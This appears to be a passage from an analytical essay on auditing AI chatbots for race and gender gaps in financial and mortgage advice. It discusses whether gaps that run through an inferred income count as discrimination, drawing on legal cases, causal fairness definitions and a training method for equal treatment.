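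Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggested a model might infer that a man from a minority group would take longer to find another job. The prompt stated the person's employment and income but not how easily they could replace the job, so the model could still have inferred this attribute.

The investment scenario also specified a low risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is the most obvious possible explanation for a gender gap in equity advice, but Meta AI still recommended fewer stocks to women. If this result recurred over many runs, it would be good evidence that risk tolerance does not explain the whole gap. But the university's account mentions no repeated runs. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompts five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Two answers to an identical prompt would then differ by about 7 points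 on average, which is larger than most measured gender gaps in equity advice.

All seven chatbots advised every retiree to withdraw 4% of their savings a year. This is a well-known rule of thumb in financial planning, so the models had little need to infer anything about the user. A familiar rule can close a demographic gap in much the same way as including a price in the prompt.

### When the model estimates the user's finances

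*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o about invented people in India. Their profiles gave details such as sex, age, education and employment, but no amounts of money. GPT-4o gave each person financial advice and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed it.

Before the advice, GPT-4o inferred that men had, on average, 60% more total resources than women with otherwise identical profiles. After the advice, the gap was 47%, but in rupees it had grown from 99,300 to 123,300. About four-fifths of the final rupee gap was therefore there before the advice.

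This is strong evidence that gender affected what GPT-4o inferred about people's finances. It is weaker evidence that these inferences affected the advice, because the model produced the estimates and the advice together. Stating the same wealth, income and savings for everyone would show whether the advice still differed.

Mahajan also reports that adding the person's district reduced the final gap from 46.8% to 7.9%, and concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But every profile with a district had an age of 25, while the profiles without one ranged from 18 to 70. GPT-4o's estimates of initial wealth averaged about 14,000 rupees at age 25 and 699,000 at age 70, so older profiles had a large influence on the average gap when no district was given.

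Comparing people of the same age gives a different result. Among 25-year-olds, the median man had 6.7% more than the median woman after the advice when the profile gave no district, and 15.4% more when it did. The 6.7% gap comes from only 54 men and 54 women and is not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether adding the district widened the gap, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed.

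The profiles that stated a caste covered the full range of ages, so they are easier to compare with the original profiles. The final gap was 49.4% with caste and 46.8% without it. Adding information about a person does not necessarily narrow a gap, especially if the model still has to infer the facts that matter most to the advice.

### Telling the model to be fair

Auditors and developers can also keep the facts the same and tell the model how to treat them. Bowen and colleagues repeated all 6,000 mortgage prompts with an extra sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The racial gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

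The effect depended on how the instruction was worded. When the team instead told the model to comply with fair-lending laws, the approval gap fell by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. The team suggests that legal language might work less well because it is less related to the decision.

The "no bias" instruction reduced the racial difference in recommended interest rates, but it also lowered rates overall. They fell by an average of 0.11 points for White applicants and 0.32 for Black applicants. The instruction also slightly reduced the effect of the credit score on White applicants' rates.

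Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had already tried similar instructions on Claude 2.0, using the DiscrimEval benchmark they introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. In some settings, the model favoured women and people who were not White. Instructions such as telling it that discrimination was illegal reduced these differences, so an instruction can shrink a gap whichever group it favours.

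Another approach is to tell the model not to guess the user's demographic group, as Panda and colleagues did in the DAIQ study. Their instruction made models name a group less often, but unstated guesses may still influence the advice.

An auditor studying income could use a more specific instruction, such as "Don't assume anything about my income that I haven't told you." Closing the gap this way wouldn't prove that it came from inferred income, because the instruction might act as a general request for fairness and also change how the model responds to the word "woman".

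### Why a successful instruction does not identify the route

In the invented equity example, the model's recommendations are 13 points lower for women than for men when the prompt does not state an income. Suppose an instruction to be fair cuts this gap to about 5 or 6 points. The table shows three ways that could happen. As before, we assume the model treats a stated income like an inferred one.

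| How the instruction changes the model | Gap, income unstated | Gap, higher income stated | Gap, low income stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −13 | −4 | −10 |
| It infers a low income no more often for women than for men | −5.2 | −4 | −10 |
| It gives women and men with the same income the same advice | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| It adds 7.5 points to every woman's recommendation | −5.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 |

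In the second row, the instruction removes the inferred route and leaves the direct one. In the third, it removes the direct route and leaves the inferred one. In the last, both routes remain and the model compensates for them. The gaps with income unstated are almost the same across these cases, so an audit that only added the instruction could not distinguish them.

Testing the instruction with stated incomes would separate these explanations. If the gap at each stated income stays the same, the instruction probably changed what the model infers. If the gap disappears at both incomes, the instruction probably changed how the model treats women and men with the same income. If women start to receive higher recommendations than men at the higher income, the model has probably overcompensated. Adding this test would double the number of answers in the earlier example from 2,088 to 4,176.

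The mortgage study includes part of this design, because its prompts always stated the applicant's finances. The instruction therefore can't have worked mainly by stopping the model from guessing the credit score, income or debts. The following figures, from the team's regression, provide another clue. They show how much higher the recommended interest rates were for Black applicants at different credit scores.

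| Credit score | No instruction | "No bias" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.49 points | 0.18 points |
| 715 | 0.35 points | 0.14 points |
| 790 | 0.21 points | 0.10 points |

The gap fell by 0.31 points at the lowest score and about 0.12 at the highest, more than half in each case. If the model had taken a fixed amount off Black applicants' rates, the gap would have fallen by the same number of points at every score. The uneven drop suggests that race had less influence on the recommendation. But race could have influenced the original recommendation through the label itself or through a guess about something the application left out, such as job security.

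The route may not matter to a developer who only wants to reduce the gap. An instruction is easy to add, and the developer can put it where users never see it. The route matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the instruction will also work for other questions, or whether asking users for more information would make it unnecessary.

### Comparing the audits

The gaps came closest to zero when a number in the prompt or a familiar rule nearly determined the answer. They tended to remain when the model had to weigh several facts. The table compares the main studies, including Foltyn and Olsson's earlier test of investment advice.

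| Study | Cue | Facts in the prompt | What remained | Same questions without the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's in a Name?* | Name | A price, previous salary, rating or similar number | Little in most questions, but a 7-point racial gap in one election | Yes |
| Foltyn and Olsson | "Man" or "woman" | Richer information about the investor | A smaller gap | Yes |
| Bowen and colleagues | Race label, name or city | Income, debts, credit score and loan details | A racial gap in approvals and interest rates | No |
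| Choukhmane and colleagues | Gender or race label | Whatever the writer mentioned | A gap by gender, none detected by race | No |
| University of Georgia | Race and gender | Age, family and, in two scenarios, employment and income | Differences in some chatbots | No |
| Mahajan | Gender | Age, education, employment and sometimes caste or district, but no finances | A large gap in estimated resources | Not applicable |

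Only the first two studies in the table can show how much a gap changed when the same questions included more facts. Fuentes and Mueller made a similar comparison when they added an occupation, which generally narrowed the gaps in reading level. The other studies measure a gap at only one level of detail, so a large gap might have been even larger without the stated facts, or the facts might have made no difference.

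Averaging the results would also combine outcomes with different units, such as an approval rate, an interest rate and an equity share. Converting each into a percentage reduction would not solve the problem, because the added facts differ in how much they determine the answer. Stating the market value of a bicycle removes nearly all of a gap because it almost answers the question, while stating an investor's income leaves much more to decide.

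The studies also differ in whom the advice is for. In *What's in a Name?*, the user is buying a bicycle, and the name belongs to the seller. A low offer is bad for a seller named Jamal but may be good for the user. In the mortgage study, the model assesses an applicant on the lender's behalf. The cue describes the person who will follow the advice only in the financial advice studies. A model might respond differently to "I am a woman" than to a woman's name on an application, even if it inferred the same things about both women.

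Finally, the studies used models from different periods. Most of the evidence on anchors and mortgages comes from tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, while the gender-label experiment used GPT-5.2. The mortgage study found a racial gap and the newer investment study did not detect one, but the difference could be due to the model, the task or the facts in the prompt. Running the mortgage prompts on GPT-5.2, with and without the applicants' finances, would help separate these explanations.

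## Whether a gap that runs through an inferred attribute is discrimination

In the earlier example, the gap vanishes at every stated income. When users didn't state their income, the model recommended that men put an average of 76% of their savings in equities and women 70%. It recommended 80% to anyone who stated a higher income and 60% to anyone who stated a low one. The whole 6-point gap arose because the model inferred a low income for half the women and a fifth of the men. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the model discriminated against women.

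### The case that the model was filling in missing facts

Good investment advice depends on income, so the model has to assume one to answer a user who doesn't give it. Defenders of the model can point out that it treated women and men alike whenever their income was given, and that its assumption may have served many users well.

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko imagine a model that gives racial minorities more conservative investment advice. Race correlates with wealth, and low-risk investments generally suit people with few resources, so minorities might do better financially with this model than with one that ignored the correlation. Salinas and his co-authors do not endorse the practice, and argue that any such disparity should result from a deliberate decision that weighs the benefits against harms such as stigma and paternalism. A developer who learns of a gap only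 from an audit has not made that decision.

The equity example shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose that 80% and 60% are the right recommendations for the two incomes, that the model is right about how many women and men have low incomes, and that equal numbers of women and men ask for advice. A model that knew only the user's sex could recommend 76% to every man and 70% to every woman, while a model that knew nothing about the user could recommend 73% to everyone. The table shows how far each model's recommendations would be from the right ones, on average.

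| What the model knows | Average error for men | Average error for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 points | 10 points |
| Sex | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| Income | 0 points | 0 points |

Knowing the user's sex improves the advice to men but not, on average, the advice to women. Lowering the recommendation for women from 73% to 70% brings it 3 points closer to what suits low-income women and moves it 3 points further from what suits higher-income women. Women gain slightly if large errors matter more than small ones, but asking about income helps everyone far more. The case for guessing income from sex is therefore strongest when the model can't ask or the user would rather not say.

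### Judging a person by a group average

In this example, a higher-income woman should hold 80% in equities, but the model recommends 70% to her and 76% to a man with the same income. Her recommendation is 10 percentage points too low even though the model's assumption is right about women on average.

According to Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, US law as of January 2025 distinguished two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The standard example is a policy that explicitly depends on the characteristic. The Constitution generally prohibits disparate treatment by governments, and federal and state laws prohibit it in most private decisions.

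Disparate impact occurs when a policy does not depend on a protected characteristic but still disadvantages one group without a sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded a disproportionate number of Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job. Disparate impact is illegal only in certain areas, such as employment, credit and housing.

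Whether a gap in AI advice resembles disparate treatment or disparate impact depends partly on the cue. Salinas and his co-authors see their results as possible evidence of disparate impact, because they varied names and not race, and because a model's intent is hard to determine. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, for example, argue that employment law should protect people whom an employer regards as Black, whatever their actual race. If the advice changes when "I am a man" is replaced with "I am a woman", the gap looks more like disparate treatment, since the advice depends on the characteristic itself. If the model instead inferred a low income from mentions of double shifts, and women mentioned them more often, the gap would look more like disparate impact.

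In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a gap that ran entirely through an inferred attribute. According to the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Women's pensions cost more because women live longer than men on average, so the department made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men for the same monthly pension.

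The department essentially made a mediation argument. It claimed that the higher contributions were based on longevity, not sex, which would have made them legal under an exception in the Equal Pay Act. The Court quoted a lower-court judge's statement that "Sex is exactly what it is based on" and rejected the defence because the department had used only sex to predict how long each employee would live.

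Both sides accepted that women live longer as a group. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women would have taken home less pay for years and received nothing in return. The Court held that the law protects individuals, and that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it doesn't fit. It also applied a simple test of whether the department would have treated a person differently but for that person's sex. In mediation terms, this test concerns the total effect, so an effect that runs through inferred longevity counts as much as any other.

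Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from this part of the ruling. He noted that studies had repeatedly confirmed the accuracy of sex-based longevity tables, and that employers cannot know when a particular employee will die. He therefore considered it rational to let them use the tables. His argument is weaker when applied to income, because a chatbot can ask users what they earn.

The ruling interprets an employment law, so it does not determine whether a chatbot's investment advice is legal. The women in Los Angeles also had no choice about paying, whereas a user can ignore advice if she realises it rests on an assumption.

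### Whether the inference is accurate

Economists who study statistical discrimination have increasingly asked whether the beliefs behind it are true, as Aislinn Bohren and her co-authors did in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg in which users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared to misjudge women's and men's abilities.

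Suppose that only 30% of the women who ask the model for advice have a low income, not the 50% it assumes. With the correct share, its average recommendation to women would be 74%, only 2 points below the figure for men. The other 4 points of the gap come from overestimating how many women have a low income. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy might accept the 2 points when a woman's income is unknown but object to the other 4, while someone who agrees with the *Manhart* majority would object to all 6.

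Stating the user's income closes the gap whether the model's belief about income is true or false, so this test cannot show whether the belief is true. An auditor would also need to know the incomes of the people who ask for such advice, who may be richer than the general population.

Escudé and colleagues show that more information can widen a gap caused by false beliefs. In their model, firms cannot see how skilled a worker is. They start with a belief about the worker's group, update it using evidence such as test scores, and pay the worker what they expect the worker to produce.

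Better evidence then lets firms match workers to suitable tasks, which never lowers a group's average pay. It also corrects false beliefs, which usually raises average pay for a group that firms had underestimated and lowers it for one they had overestimated.

In one of their examples, half the workers in each of two groups are skilled, but firms believe that three-quarters of the favoured group and a quarter of the other are. Firms can assign a worker to a routine task, which produces 1 if the worker is skilled and 0 otherwise, or to a high-stakes task, which produces 4 if the worker is skilled and loses 4 otherwise. The table gives average pay when firms can use a test that correctly identifies a worker's skill a given percentage of the time.

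| Accuracy of the test | Favoured group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The gap widens as the test's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Firms already give the high-stakes task to members of the favoured group who pass the test, and a more accurate test makes those workers seem much more valuable. Firms are not yet confident enough to give the task to members of the other group who pass. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg had shown that better information narrows the gap in a simpler model with no choice of task.

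Something similar could happen with advice. A model might suggest applying for a promotion only when it rates the user as quite likely to be qualified. Adding the same mildly impressive fact to a man's prompt and a woman's could then lead it to encourage the man but not the woman. This might help explain why adding a description sometimes widened the gaps in GPT-4's answers while adding a number usually closed them, although nobody has tested this.

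### Declaring which routes are permitted

Computer scientists have turned these disagreements into formal definitions of fairness. One of the strictest is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the condition as:

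P(Yₐ = y | Z = z, A = a) = P(Yₐ′ = y | Z = z, A = a)

A is the person's actual group, Z is what the decision-maker can observe about them, and Yₐ and Yₐ′ are the decisions they would receive as a member of group a or group a′. Any effect of group on the decision counts as unfair, whatever route it takes, so the 6-point gap in equity advice is unfair.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments their chances of admission were about the same as men's or slightly better. Chiappa and Gillam do not regard an effect that runs through department choice as unfair, so they require only that the decision stay the same when the person's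 group changes along the unfair routes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this kind of definition can become the same as counterfactual fairness if it covers every route.

Someone has to decide which routes from a demographic attribute to an outcome are unfair. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of an employer that uses a fitness test. If men score higher on average, the test creates a route from sex to hiring. That route may be acceptable for a construction job but not for an accounting job.

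Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label these choices in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. A sceptic objects to every route from the attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, while someone with a more "benevolent" view objects only to routes through a proxy.

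Two auditors could use these labels to reach opposite verdicts about the equity advice.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Inferred income is a resolving variable | Inferred income is a proxy for sex |
| Forbidden route | Sex → advice | Sex → inferred income → advice |
| Effect along that route | 0 points | −6 points |
| Verdict | Fair | Unfair |

The auditors already agree on every number, so more data would not resolve this. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes labelling the variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

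The comparison with Berkeley is imperfect because the women there had actually applied to the competitive departments, whereas a woman who asks about equities has not told the model that she has a low income, and may not have one. Someone can therefore consistently accept advice that depends on a user's real income and still object when a model infers her income from her sex.

The same distinction matters for a legal test that Nabi and Shpitser quote from a 1996 appeals court ruling. The test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser interpret this as the natural direct effect, with the applicant's qualifications held fixed. But the model's guess about income is not a fact about the user, so it still changes, along with the advice, when "woman" becomes "man" and everything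 true of the user stays the same. An indirect effect through inferred income would then count as discrimination under the test.

A developer who agrees that a route is unfair still has to choose how to correct it. Chiappa and Gillam's method treats everyone as a member of a baseline group along the unfair routes. Women would receive an average recommendation of 76% if men were the baseline, and men would receive 70% if women were. Either choice closes the gap, but the first gives women riskier advice and the second gives men more cautious advice.

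### Whether income is part of what sex means

All of these definitions treat sex and income as separate variables, one of which affects the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what a social group is. They criticize modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one link in a causal diagram and leave everything else unchanged. Without modularity, it is unclear how to separate a direct effect from an indirect one.

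They use religion to illustrate the problem. A researcher might try to estimate the effect of being Catholic that doesn't run through attending Mass, accepting the Pope's authority or believing in the Resurrection. But these beliefs and practices are much of what makes someone Catholic, rather than effects of being Catholic, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a different substance, so we can't learn from it how water would behave without hydrogen. Similarly, if all Catholics stopped going to Mass and attended synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does today.

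Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the Berkeley diagram, which shows sex influencing the choice of department. They argue that the association between men and mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means socially, and not merely an effect of sex. On their view, discrimination is wrong because it acts on these social meanings. Without them, treating people badly because of their sex would be like treating them badly for having size 8 feet, which is mean or irrational but not a distinct kind of wrong.

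If lower pay is likewise part of women's social position, then "the gap ran through income, not sex" is a false contrast. The same could be true of marital status or caring responsibilities. An auditor who stated all of these would hold fixed much of what sex means socially, so the remaining gap would not be the effect of sex alone.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow also treat race as a combination of many elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. But they argue that researchers can study some of these elements separately, or study how people react to a racial cue, without claiming to change anyone's race.

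Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson had proposed another way around the problem in 2014, when they examined what it means to adjust racial differences in health for income or education. They asked how much of the difference would remain if the two groups had the same distribution of income. This requires imagining a change in people's incomes but not in their race. In the equity example, it is meaningful to say that the gap would disappear if the model inferred low incomes equally often for women and men, even if "the direct effect of sex" is not a meaningful quantity.

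One reply specific to audits is that the researcher changes a cue rather than a person's race or sex. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend distinguishing race or sex from observable signs of it, such as a name, which researchers can change. Changing "man" to "woman" in a prompt that states an income of $140,000 has a well-defined effect on the model's answer, whichever theory of sex is right.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate part of this reply. They agree that it is easy to tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and to observe the decision, but they deny that this isolates the effect of being Catholic. Under their objection, an auditor can still report that women and men who state the same income get the same advice. Concluding that the model discriminates by income and not by sex requires separating the effect of sex from the effect of income, and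 they reject that kind of separation.

### Training a model to know when the difference matters

Developers have to decide how a model should behave even if the philosophical question is unresolved. Demir and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained a small model to treat groups equally, but only when race or sex was irrelevant to the question. They used AI models to create 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in sex (female or male) or race (Black or White), and to label each pair under a policy written with experts.

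| Label | Pairs | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give both users the same substance and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

These labels serve much the same purpose as declaring which routes are permitted, but they apply to one question at a time. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements.

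The team first showed that ordinary training can make unequal treatment worse. Developers often improve a model by having it write many answers, scoring them with a second model called a reward model, and reinforcing the highest-scoring ones. In 69% of comparisons, the team's reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a White person than when it mentioned a Black person. It scored the same answer higher for a man than for a woman in 74% of comparisons. It also tended to give higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt. Training on its scores made the answers more helpful overall but increased the differences between groups.

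Their most successful remedy compares the answers for two groups as if both were for the same person. It takes the answers written for a man, changes gendered words such as "he" to "she", and scores them alongside the answers written for a woman, using the woman's prompt. It then does the reverse with the man's prompt. The training penalises any difference in average scores, so the model learns to give both users equally good answers, which need not be identical.

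Three other AI models judged the results and gave this method the highest scores for consistency in substance, tone and assumed ability, though they agreed with one another only moderately. None of the team's methods fully prevented the differences from growing during training, and the gaps in yes-or-no decisions on DiscrimEval still increased.

The team also trained the model on a mixture of questions and applied the equal-treatment penalty only to the invariant pairs. According to the judges, ordinary training made the answers to dependent questions worse, while the new method kept them close to their original quality. But on a separate multiple-choice test, the new method produced a less accurate model than ordinary training did when the right answer required treating groups differently, a loss that measuring only equal treatment would have missed.

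Some of the labels are easy to dispute. When a user who said they were Black asked one version of the model how to reach a long-term savings goal, it recommended Black-led financial institutions, churches and mentors. A user who said they were White got more general advice. The team counts the difference as a failure because they labelled the pair invariant, but some users might find the suggestions useful.

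The method could also miss the 6-point gap in equity advice. If the reward model gave recommendations of 76% and 70% the same score, the average scores would match and the training would leave the gap in place. The method also uses only the finished answers, so it doesn't distinguish a gap that runs through inferred income from a direct one.

Whether a gap counts as discrimination can depend heavily on how an inference is used. Demir and colleagues label a pair dependent if sex changes an assessment of health or risk. "How long will my savings need to last?" might qualify, because women live longer on average. The *Manhart* majority did not let an employer charge women more for the same reason. These positions are compatible, because the employer applied the average to every woman, whereas a user who is told that women tend to live longer can weigh this against what she knows about her own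 health. She can assess cautious investment advice in the same way only if she is told that it is based on an assumed low income.
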